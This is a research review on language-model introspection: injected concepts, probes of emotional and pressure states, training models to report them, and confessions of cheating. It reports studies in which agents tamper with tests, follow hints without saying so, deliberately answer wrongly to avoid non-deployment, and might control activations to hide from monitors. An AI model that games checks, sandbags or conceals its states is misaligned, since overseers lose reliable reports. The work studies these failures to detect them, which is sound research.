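An agent that usually avoids shortcuts may still take one after failing nine times. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that an evaluation that starts every run with a fresh copy of a model tests it in only one state. They recommend giving models a history of successes and failures before measuring how they behave.

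## Whether models can notice changes in their own internal states

A coding agent that writes "I'm getting frustrated" after its eighth failed attempt may only be inferring this from the error messages. It may also be imitating human writing, in which authors and characters often examine their own feelings.

Models readily describe states they are not in. Black and Bloom (2026), in *Machinic Psychopharmacology*, let two of Alibaba's Qwen models take "drugs" that steered their activations. In some runs the drugs secretly did nothing, but the models often acted intoxicated anyway.

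Even when a model's answers match its activations, it may have worked them out from the text. Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B a series of sentences about everyday actions, each with a label computed from the model's own activations, and the model learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that predicting these labels did not require access to the activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it, predicted one set of labels at least as well as the model did. When they computed the labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always given the most common label.

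To separate noticing from inference, researchers have to change the state and leave the text alone.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

In concept injection, researchers steer a model with a known concept and then ask whether it notices anything unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in October 2025) used this method to test nine Claude models.

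Lindsey built directions for 50 words, such as "oceans", by asking a model to talk about each word, recording the activations just before the reply, and subtracting the average activations for other words. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. In the injection trials, Lindsey added one of the directions to the activations from just before the question until the end of the reply.

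Another model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because steered models tend to talk about the injected concept anyway, and a model that has just written an out-of-place word can infer from its own text that something is wrong. In one trial, for example, Claude denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal mental state, and then took the denial back.

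The wording of the question also matters. If a researcher pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model may answer "love" only because the push made that word more likely. The push alone is less likely to produce a correct answer if the researcher asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought. To say yes when there is one and no when there isn't, the model has to register something about its state before it answers. Lindsey calls this a metacognitive representation and accepts that the experiments give only indirect evidence for it.

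Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the comparison, did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best setting. For Opus 4.1, that setting was a moderate injection about two thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, the models made no false claims in 100 trials. This makes the 20% success rate stronger evidence of detection, since a model that was only pretending to notice injected thoughts would sometimes have reported one that wasn't there.

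Opus 4.1 usually missed weak injections. Strong ones dominated its reply, so it wrote about vegetables instead of answering the question. At intermediate strengths, it sometimes denied an injection that was visibly affecting what it wrote: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey also tested more mundane explanations. Injecting the same concepts before unrelated questions whose answer was no did not produce more yes answers. Opus 4.1 also did not seem to be claiming detection just so it could mention the concept, because it still succeeded 18% of the time when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It noticed random directions only when they were much stronger, and then in just 9 of 100 trials.

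In all of these trials, the model had been told what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. This weak result is more relevant to self-regulation, because an agent failing at a task isn't told what to look for.

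### Remembering what it meant to say

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether Claude consults its earlier internal states when it isn't asked to introspect. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually called it an accident.

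Lindsey then added the bread direction to the activations from before the reply. Claude accepted the word as intentional more often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Adding a random concept had less effect, and adding bread only after the reply did not work. Because the sentence had not changed, Claude could not have relied only on whether the word fitted it. It must have based its answer partly on a record of what it had been about to say.

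This experiment is closer to what a coding agent needs, because the agent would have to check its earlier states while doing other work. It also shows how such a check can fail, since Claude claimed to have chosen a word that it had not. The most effective layer differed from the one in the injected-thoughts experiment. Lindsey concludes that models have several narrow mechanisms for introspection, so a model that can recall an intention may still be unable to detect a mood.

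### What open models detect but do not report

Outside researchers cannot inject concepts into Claude, so the follow-up studies use models with public weights. The clearest improvement on Lindsey's method is to stop the injection before asking the question. A language model stores internal results for each token it processes and can use them when processing later tokens. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an opening message and a fixed, empty reply. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without an injection, so the model could tell the difference only through the stored results.

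The researchers measured the probability that Qwen assigned to "yes". With a plain description of the experiment, injection raised it only from 0.2% to 0.3%. After they added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Qwen's intermediate layers contained information about an injection even when the model answered "no". When the researchers decoded each intermediate layer as if it were the last, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the final two or three of the network's 64 layers. A model's "no" answer is therefore weak evidence that it has detected nothing.

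We shouldn't conclude that models only need accurate information about themselves. The table shows accuracy averaged over trials with and without an injection, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | No document | Document about AI introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document made Llama perform much worse. Any document helped the larger Qwen model, including one about gardening. The smaller Qwen model did best, at 84%, when the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient and added meaningless filler text. It did about as well when they falsely told it that they had fine-tuned its weights. The model seems to detect that something stands out without identifying what caused it.

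*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. The researchers divided the model's activations into features, components that each respond to a particular pattern. Features called gates push the model towards answering no by default. An injected concept activates many weaker features in the layers just after the injection, and together these suppress the gates. The weaker features vary by concept but act on the same gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their usual level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This process takes several layers, which fits a result in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) that models need enough computation after an injection to detect the signal before it fades.

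Gemma learned to detect injected thoughts in post-training. Before that, it reported one about 40% of the time, whether or not one was there. To find out which stage matters, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo, an open model whose developers publish a copy from each stage. Reliable detection first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training it only to imitate the better answers did not produce reliable detection. Pairs from any one domain produced some ability, so the subject matter was less important. Detecting injections may therefore be a by-product of learning to tell better answers from worse ones, although it isn't clear why that would help.

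Post-training also suppresses this ability. Earlier research found a direction in models' activations that drives refusals. Removing it raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states in much the same way they learn to refuse harmful requests. Some extra training can also improve detection. If a coding agent says it is under no strain, it may be saying so out of a habit learned in training, without having checked its internal state.

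### Detecting that something is wrong without knowing what

Gemma both detected an injection and named the concept in only 24.1% of trials, even after the researchers removed the refusal direction. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that detecting a change and identifying it are separate processes. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, 54% of Qwen's usable replies reported an injection, but at most 14% named the right concept.

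"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers and was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. If the models could partly detect what the researchers had injected, their wrong answers should have been related to it, as when a person trying to remember "violin" says "cello". Instead, they guessed words that were common, concrete, pleasant and calm. The tendency toward concrete and pleasant words remained when the researchers excluded "apple" answers.

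The timing of Qwen's guesses supports the same conclusion. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply, while correct ones came later, after up to 43 words on average. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in most of the later layers. They conclude that the model first detects that something is unusual and then guesses, and that continued steering eventually pushes some of the guesses towards the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people make up explanations for their behaviour after the fact.

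Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more evidence that their smaller Qwen model could identify the concept used to steer it. After turning the steering off, they gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and decoded its choice from a late layer. Under the best prompt, it chose correctly 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that traces of the concept persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their result has this limit.

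### Whether detection is just a response to disturbance

These results might not show that the models notice anything. Adding a direction disturbs the network, which may make the model less sure of every answer. Most models start out almost certain that they detect no injected thought, so any loss of certainty will make them more likely to answer "yes".

Sridharan's *Introspection or entropy?* tested this idea on 14 open models. Before a model answers a yes-or-no question, it gives each answer a score, called a logit, and the gap between the two scores reflects its confidence. Injection tended to shrink this gap whatever the question was about, including whether the Earth is flat, and the shift was largest where the model had been most confident. Averaged over the 14 models, injection did not push the question about injected thoughts further towards "yes" than it pushed the factual questions.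 Controls that only count "yes" answers, as Lindsey's did, can miss this effect, because a model that is almost certain the Earth is not flat can lose a lot of confidence without changing its answer.

Sridharan also asked the models whether they detected a thought about oceans, after injecting either oceans or something unrelated, such as masquerades. No model's answers shifted significantly more towards yes when the injected concept matched the question. But individual models differed widely from the averages. In one small Qwen model, answers to the question about injection shifted much more than answers to the factual questions, and in a larger one they shifted much less. Asking instead whether this was a trial with no injection gave mixed results, which loss of certainty does not fully explain.

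A member of Pearson-Vogel's team replied that Sridharan had left the steering on while the models answered, which adds noise and makes the injected word more likely. The team's own results look less like a general loss of certainty. Random noise of the same strength barely changed Qwen's answers, and injected concepts barely changed its answers to factual questions, although Sridharan's point about confident answers applies to those too. The team's most awkward result is that injection also moved answers towards yes on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. These answers moved by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with up to 39.1 for the question about injection, and under some prompts they moved further than the answers to that question. Uncertainty probably accounts for part of the effect.

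Lederman and Mahowald reached a similar view by asking Qwen3-235B stranger questions. At many layers, a steered Qwen was as likely to say that researchers had injected a thought into a different model as into itself, so they concentrated on layers where it did distinguish the two. Even at those layers, at one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than it affirmed any of these absurd claims, so a general tendency to agree with strange claims does not explain all of its detection.

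The work on Gemma rules out the simplest version of the objection, that some concepts happen to push the model towards saying yes. If that were the whole explanation, reversing a direction should reverse its effect. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and steered along the difference between them in both directions. In 23% of the pairs, both directions made Gemma report an injection. These reports could still come from a circuit that responds to large disturbances in either direction, which is close to what the objection describes. Many of the gates are also active around negative answers of all kinds, so they may not be specific to questions about internal states.

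Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's design, "researchers changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without injecting anything into its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. More accurate answers would not be enough to show that a model was monitoring itself. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever they exceeded a certain size could be very accurate, but few people would call that self-monitoring.

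This is a serious problem for the claim that models introspect in the way philosophers usually mean, but it matters less for self-regulation. A coding agent's pressure state comes from its prompt, in the form of eight error messages, so the agent would not need to distinguish a state caused by text from one injected by a researcher. An alarm that responded to any unusual state could still prompt the agent to stop and check. But the agent would not know what had triggered the alarm, and it would need to respond differently to desperation than to surprise at an easy solution.

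### Identifying an emotional state from its traces

Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models can identify states more like those involved in pressure-driven behavior. They built 40 directions from stories, following Sofroniew and colleagues' method for emotions in Claude. The directions included calm, anxiety, desperation, focus, dishonest flattery and the effects of real and fictional drugs.

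The researchers hid the name of each direction behind a label such as "d1". The model saw a conversation in which it had taken d1 and given an empty reply, which the researchers had written for it. They steered the model only while it processed this part of the conversation. It then had to choose the effect of d1 from ten options, and its score was the probability it assigned to the right one. For comparison, they asked again after removing the effects of steering from the stored results. The wording was identical both times and the model had written nothing while steered, so any advantage in the first score had to come from traces of steering in its earlier activations.

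Without the traces, both models scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. The traces raised the score by 14.3 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 8.2 for Qwen3-8B. About 4.5 points of the larger model's gain depended on a short essay arguing that language models can introspect. The effect was small, and even the larger model put only about a quarter of its probability on the right answer. Black and Bloom had set the strength of each direction to the level at which the models identified it best.

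Having the model choose among ten options partly answers the disturbance objection, because a general loss of certainty should not favour the right option. But Lederman and Mahowald's point still applies, since traces of desperation might make the word "desperate" more likely without the model recognising anything about itself. Even this would give a coding agent information it could not get from its text.

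Both models identified positive states better than negative ones. The traces improved identification by 18 points for positive states and 12 for negative ones in Qwen3-32B, and by 14 and 5 in Qwen3-8B. If the pattern holds for other models, the states most likely to cause trouble are among those the models notice least. However, the averages cover many different states, so they do not measure how well either model identifies desperation.

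In another version of the test, the models could write freely while steered before describing the effect, and the traces added almost nothing. Black and Bloom suggest that the steered writing had already revealed whatever the models could learn, or had misled them. Agents write constantly as they work, so this version may be a better guide to what they would do in practice. The researchers ran most of the experiments in two or three days at a hackathon and warn that parts of the work are rough.

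### Rating states that nobody injected

All of these experiments create a state artificially. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, studied states that arise naturally in conversation. They generated 40 ten-turn conversations between a simulated user and a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on everyday subjects such as planning meals or negotiating a job offer. After each turn, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, for example how happy it was. They removed each question before continuing, so the model never saw its earlier ratings. They compared the ratings with readings from probes for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity.

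The answers themselves were almost useless, because the model kept giving the same few numbers. Martorell and Bianchi therefore looked at the probability it assigned to every digit, and calculated an average:

expected rating = 0 × *P*(0) + 1 × *P*(1) + … + 9 × *P*(9)

Suppose the model always answers 7. If probability shifts from 6 to 8, the expected rating rises while the answer stays the same. The expected rating correlated with the probe readings at 0.40 to 0.76, depending on the state, and it changed as the states changed over a conversation. For some states the match was closer in larger Llama models, and in the best case it was nearly perfect in the 8B model.

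A model's ratings could correlate with its internal state without the model noticing that state, because the same conversation shapes both. For example, a model that had just discussed a pleasant holiday might infer that it ought to be happy. To check that the ratings depended on the state, Martorell and Bianchi steered the model along each direction, and the ratings moved as expected. This is good evidence that the state affects the ratings, but it doesn't show that the model recognises the state. A model steered towards happiness might favour cheerful answers to any question, just as a model steered towards "love" tends to say "love".

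As with Pearson-Vogel's hidden "yes", the model's internal probabilities contained more information than its answer. A developer who can see those probabilities could use them to monitor the model. The model itself benefits less if the rest of its reasoning can use only the written rating, because that number is nearly always the same.

Steering the model along one direction also changed how accurately it rated a different state, sometimes improving its accuracy considerably. The accuracy of a model's self-reports therefore depends on its state. Martorell and Bianchi did not test desperation, which might make self-reports more or less accurate.

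### What makes desperation hard to notice

Most of the differences between natural desperation and an injected thought about bread make desperation harder to notice. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey speculates that models detect injections by checking whether their activations fit the context. A thought about bread is out of place in a conversation about neural networks. Desperation after eight failed attempts fits the context and builds gradually, so an anomaly detector might never respond to it.

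Natural changes in a model's internal state are also small. In Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' experiments, the rise along the task-badness direction before an agent tampered with its tests was only about a tenth of a typical steering dose. Opus 4.1 mostly missed weak injections, even when given a full explanation of what to look for. These results are only loosely comparable because the models and directions differ, but they suggest that a natural pressure state may often be too weak for current models to detect.

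An agent that detects something might also misdescribe it. Lederman and Mahowald's models guessed pleasant, calm words when they could not identify what they had detected, and Black and Bloom's identified negative states less well than positive ones. An agent with the same tendencies might report that it is focused or determined when the desperation probe is at its highest. This is speculation, since nobody in these studies asked a failing agent what it noticed, but it is a reason not to rely on an agent's description of its own state.

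A pressure state may be easier for the agent to notice when it lasts longer. A state that builds over eight attempts leaves traces across thousands of tokens, and the experiments without continued steering show that models can make some use of such traces. The agent might also use them to compare its current state with its state at the start of the task, which would be more informative than a single reading.

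A direct test would give a model the same transcript of eight failures twice. Researchers would add the desperation direction while the model read one copy and subtract it while the model read the other, then stop steering and ask how much pressure it was under. Because the text would be identical, any consistent difference in the answers would have to come from the model's internal state. Black and Bloom's test already works this way, but their transcript was nearly empty and gave the model no other evidence about its state. A model that had read eight error messages might infer the same answer from the text both times and ignore its own state.

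## Training models to notice and report their states

Training could reward a model for reports that depend on its internal state rather than on the text. Most work so far has trained models on slightly different tasks, either detecting concepts that researchers inject or admitting that they took a shortcut.

### Learning to detect injected concepts

Without training, the small open model DeepSeek-7B almost never detects an injected concept. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) injected concepts at a single token of the prompt and fine-tuned the model to report the injection and name the concept. In the first version of the study, they trained it on 40 concepts and tested it on 20 others. At the best injection strength, the model detected and named 17 of the 20, and it made no false reports in 60 trials without an injection.

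The expanded version covers seven models, with 500 concepts for training and 121 held out. Half of the training examples about steering contained a concept for the model to name. In a quarter of them, the researchers injected one concept while the prompt suggested another. The rest contained random noise or no injection, to teach the model when to answer no. The table shows results for five of the models on new concepts.

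| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named correctly after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the fine-tuned models reported an injection when there was none. This version tested several injection strengths, which may be why DeepSeek-7B did worse than before.

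Despite these high scores, Fonseca Rivera and Africa do not claim that DeepSeek-7B represents its own states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) restates Lindsey's four criteria for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state, and that dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The fourth criterion is that the model must have an internal representation of the state and base its report on that, rather than translate the state directly into words. Success on new concepts shows that the skill transfers, but it doesn't establish the fourth criterion because a direct translation could transfer too.

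The researchers' later analysis of Gemma 2 9B supports this caution. Injected concept vectors start out pointing in different directions, and successive layers rotate them towards one shared direction that triggers the report. A single linear map predicted the result of this rotation fairly well, even for new concepts, which looks more like converting a signal into a report than self-monitoring. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* interprets a similar ability more favourably, because it found internal components that regulate whether information about an injection reaches the answer.

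The trained skill is also narrow. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built new directions by several other methods and scaled them to the same size. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of the injections when the directions were close to those used in training, and at most 9% when they were not. A natural pressure state might not resemble anything in the training set, so the model might fail to detect it.

A statistical model in the same study suggests another difficulty. It treats the normal variation in activations as a bell curve and gives the strength of the signal available to an ideal detector:

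signal-to-noise ratio = α√(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*)

Here α is the steering strength, *v* is the direction, and Σ describes how much the activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. A push is easiest to detect along a direction in which the activations normally vary little. This is probably true of the direction for bread, but it may not be true of the direction for desperation if an agent's activations move along it whenever its work goes well or badly.

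### Detection without resistance

Learning to detect steering did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered models towards wrong answers to factual questions and counted how often they gave those answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% before detection training to 39.6% after it, and it also rose in the other four models tested. Part of the reason is that the original models often wrote gibberish under strong steering, which did not count as the wrong answer, while the fine-tuned models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

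The training did other damage. Gemma's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%. Fonseca Rivera and Africa think detecting a concept and generating text use different pathways, so the signal that triggers the report does not counteract the concept's effect on everything else the model writes. The models gained what Nelson and Narens call monitoring, but not what they call control.

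### An ability that is present but rarely used

Fine-tuning on thousands of examples could teach a model something new or bring out something it could already do. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues used a much smaller change to distinguish the two possibilities. They trained a single vector, which they added to Gemma 3 27B's activations at one layer for every input. The training covered 400 concepts, with and without injections, and the target replies either named the injected concept or said there was none.

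On 100 new concepts, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, while false reports stayed at zero. When the researchers started the reply with a yes, so that the model only had to name the concept, the vector improved naming by just 21.9 points. Much of the gain therefore came from greater readiness to report.

The vector is the same in every trial, so information about whether a concept is present must come from the rest of the network. The vector helped even when the researchers injected the concept at a later layer than the one where the vector acts. Macar and colleagues conclude that it mainly makes the model's reports more assertive without changing the underlying mechanism. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had found a similar effect with a document in the prompt, an even lighter intervention.

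This is encouraging for anyone who wants a coding agent to report pressure. But both results concern injected concepts, and they give no reason to think the same vector would help with pressure that arises naturally.

### Rewarding models for admitting shortcuts

Another approach trains the model to admit what it did rather than report its state. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, called a "confession", that a developer can request after the model has answered. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. During reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that score well, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the score for the main answer, so a model that cheated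 keeps the reward for its answer and earns another for admitting that it cheated.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not just those with violations, so it partly depends on how often the model misbehaved.

In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It could not count reliably, so it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which fooled a weak judge. In its confession, it admitted that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. OpenAI used the same weak judge to train both the answers and the confessions. The answers got worse in ways the judge missed, but the model eventually confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the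 rule.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this with a calculation in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so hacking earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also have a 50% chance of succeeding, but the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily check. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, it earns more reward than a lie. The argument depends on the model knowing that it cheated, and most of the failed confessions came from models that had misunderstood the task or not realised their mistake.

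In follow-up tests of a newer version, training mostly made the model more likely to confess outright to misbehaviour instead of saying it was unsure. Confessions appeared to decline in one test, where the prompt said a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and the model deliberately gave wrong answers. Afterwards it often admitted the answers were wrong without saying why it had given them. A coding agent might similarly confess to deleting a test but leave out the pressure that led to it.

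An admission is more useful if it comes earlier. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to mention shortcuts while it was still reasoning. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and found cases where a hint changed the model's answer but its reasoning didn't mention the hint. They had Claude edit the reasoning to acknowledge the hint, then fine-tuned Llama on the result. Finally, they trained Llama with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers whenever a hint pointed to them. The table gives results for kinds of hint that were not in the fine-tuning.

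| Training before reinforcement learning | Hint-driven answers that acknowledged the hint, after it | All answers that were undetected hacks, after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 88% |
| To ignore hints | 1% | 99% |
| To acknowledge hints | 94% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the hints almost every time, so acknowledging a shortcut did not stop them from taking it. The middle row shows a risk of trying to train pressure-driven behaviour away. Training the model to ignore hints reduced their influence at first, but once cheating was rewarded, the model cheated as much as the others and almost never mentioned it.

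Models without such training still don't reliably mention their shortcuts. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) examined models that had learned reward hacking through reinforcement learning. Their reasoning mentioned the hack inconsistently, and mostly in passing.

### Between the state and the act

In detection training, a model learns to report a state that a researcher put there. Confessions describe what a model did, after it has done it. Llama made its acknowledgements before answering, but they were about a hint in the prompt, which any reader could see. A coding agent can learn that it deleted a test by rereading its own transcript, so it could confess perfectly without noticing its own state.

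Confessions might still draw on more than the text. Barak and colleagues point out that the confessing model can access the activations from its original answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They want to test whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own conduct than about another model's. If they are not, confession training may teach little more than careful reading. There is some evidence that honesty learned on one subject carries over to others. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes also became more willing to admit hidden objectives. An objective is closer to an internal state than a factual mistake is, but it is not a passing condition like pressure.

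*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026) comes nearest to closing the gap. Ferrara took the pain direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found and added it to three open models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked the models what, if anything, had changed. Steering alters what a model writes, so each model also answered with no steering after reading its altered text. Only the difference between the two sets of answers counted as evidence of noticing.

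There was almost no difference. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 steered trials. Even when the steering stayed on while the models answered, they named pain in at most 1.9% of trials at about the strength used in the original work. Yet a probe that read the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The state also affected what the models did. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 29% under the sadness direction.

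Ferrara then trained the models to report their state. Each training transcript contained an answer the model had written without steering, so the text was the same whichever steering direction Ferrara added. On 40 new tasks, the two smaller models named the right state every time. The information needed to report the state was therefore available, but the untrained models did not use it.

But the skill hardly transferred to new states. After training on six directions, Qwen2.5-7B recognised five new ones 0% to 6% of the time and called sadness "pain" in every trial. It did better when Ferrara asked in the first person how it felt, naming anger in 51% of trials, but Llama 3.1 8B failed with both wordings. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models named most new concepts after training on 500, so six directions may be too few. To get reports of desperation, a developer would probably have to train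 the model on desperation or something close to it.

One of Ferrara's results is a particular problem for self-regulation, because the pain state made Qwen2.5-7B less likely to report it accurately. After the model had pressed a button that harmed the user, it named pain in 15.2% of reports based on the transcript alone, but in only 5.8% when Ferrara added the pain direction back.

### Training on states that arise naturally

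Ferrara's doses ranged from 30% to 150% of the typical size of the activations, far more than the natural rise of about 2.3% before Qwen tampered with its tests. Natural pressure may therefore be much harder to report.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report states that occur in ordinary use, though not emotional ones. Some models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and choose a few of them for each token. Geiping asked such models questions like which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". The answer is not in the text, but anyone with access to the activations can check it. The models learned to answer most kinds of question, including how uncertain their next-word predictions had been, without losing general abilities.

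The method depends on up-to-date labels because training changes the model's weights, which changes the states it is learning to report. If the labels describe an earlier version of the model, it can match them only by guessing from the text. Geiping therefore computed each label from the same forward pass used to train the model, and gave less weight to examples where the most common answer for that word was correct.

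Even so, the reports may depend partly on the text. Tiny rounding differences between two ways of running the same model sometimes change which of two nearly tied experts it uses. In those cases, the trained model named one of the two but was no better than chance at picking the right one. When Geiping forced the model to use different experts, its accuracy mostly stayed well above chance, which suggests that the reports also depend to some extent on the state itself.

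*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) shows that a model's reports can track an internal signal without depending on it. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model to report a natural internal signal but kept the fine-tuning from changing how the model processed its input. The reports still tracked the signal in ordinary use about as well as before, but they were no better than chance when the researchers changed the signal directly. The model had learned to report something that usually accompanied the signal. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) notes in its summary of related work that training on examples in which researchers have altered the signal reduces this problem.

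### A direct experiment on pressure

These studies supply most of what a direct experiment would need. It could begin with coding agents working on impossible tasks, without steering. The label for each turn would be the rise in a task-badness probe's reading since the start of the run, and the agent would learn to report it. Researchers would recompute the labels as training changed the agent's weights, and would emphasize turns where a second model guessed the label wrong from the transcript alone.

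Natural runs alone could not show that the reports depend on the state rather than the transcript, because the same transcript produces nearly the same state every time. Both the training and the test examples would therefore have to include identical transcripts with opposite steering, at strengths close to the natural rise in pressure. The examples could also include a question about the turn at which the pressure began to rise. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses a similar question, training small models to say which of ten sentences carried an injected thought. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would not do better on such a question.

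*Don't Ask* (2026) found that asking a model to rate its state disturbs that state, and found no strong evidence that the rating reflects the state before the question. Researchers should therefore take the probe reading first, then ask the question in a copy of the conversation that they later discard.

As with confessions, the reward should depend only on accuracy, so that the agent is not penalized for reporting high pressure. The researchers might also keep the reporting skill in a separate set of weights that they switch off while the agent works, as *Split Personality Training* does. This would protect the agent's other abilities from the kind of damage seen in Gemma. The agent could then act on a report only if the researchers put it back into the conversation.

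The main result would be how often the agent reported rising pressure before its first edit to a test file. In Qwen, the runs that led to tampering began to diverge from the others about five turns before it happened, which leaves a short but usable interval for a report. Solvable tasks would show how often the agent raised false alarms. Honest runs with high readings would be equally informative, because an agent that notices its state should report pressure in those too. If it reported pressure only before cheating, it would be predicting its conduct rather than detecting its state.

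## Whether models can change their internal states on request

An agent that reported its rising pressure accurately would still have to do something about it. It could leave the pressure alone and change its behaviour, or it could try to lower the pressure directly, as an anxious person might by concentrating on their breathing. Researchers have tested a simple version of the second option. They ask a model to raise or lower a chosen internal state, then measure whether the state changes. (Much of this work comes from people worried that models could use such control to hide from monitors that read activations.)

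### Scores computed from a model's own activations

In human neurofeedback, researchers convert a person's brain activity into a score, such as a fear score while the person looks at pictures of spiders, and show them the score in real time. The person tries to change it with any mental strategy that works, such as imagining a friendly spider.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, adapted this method for language models. They used short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over all the tokens and projected the average onto a chosen direction:

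*a* = *w*ᵀ*h̄*

Here *h̄* is the average activation, *w* is the direction and *a* is the score. Sentences that scored above the median got the label 1, and the rest got 0.

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of several thousand. A sentence has two tokens, with activations (1, 2) and (3, 0), so the average is (2, 1). If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If the median score is 1.5, the sentence is above it and gets the label 1.

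The model saw up to 256 sentences with their labels, but no description of the direction the labels were based on. In the reporting task, it had to predict the label of a new sentence. In the control task, it had to produce a given label. In some runs it wrote its own sentence, and in others the researchers supplied a randomly chosen sentence as its response, so it could succeed only by processing that sentence differently.

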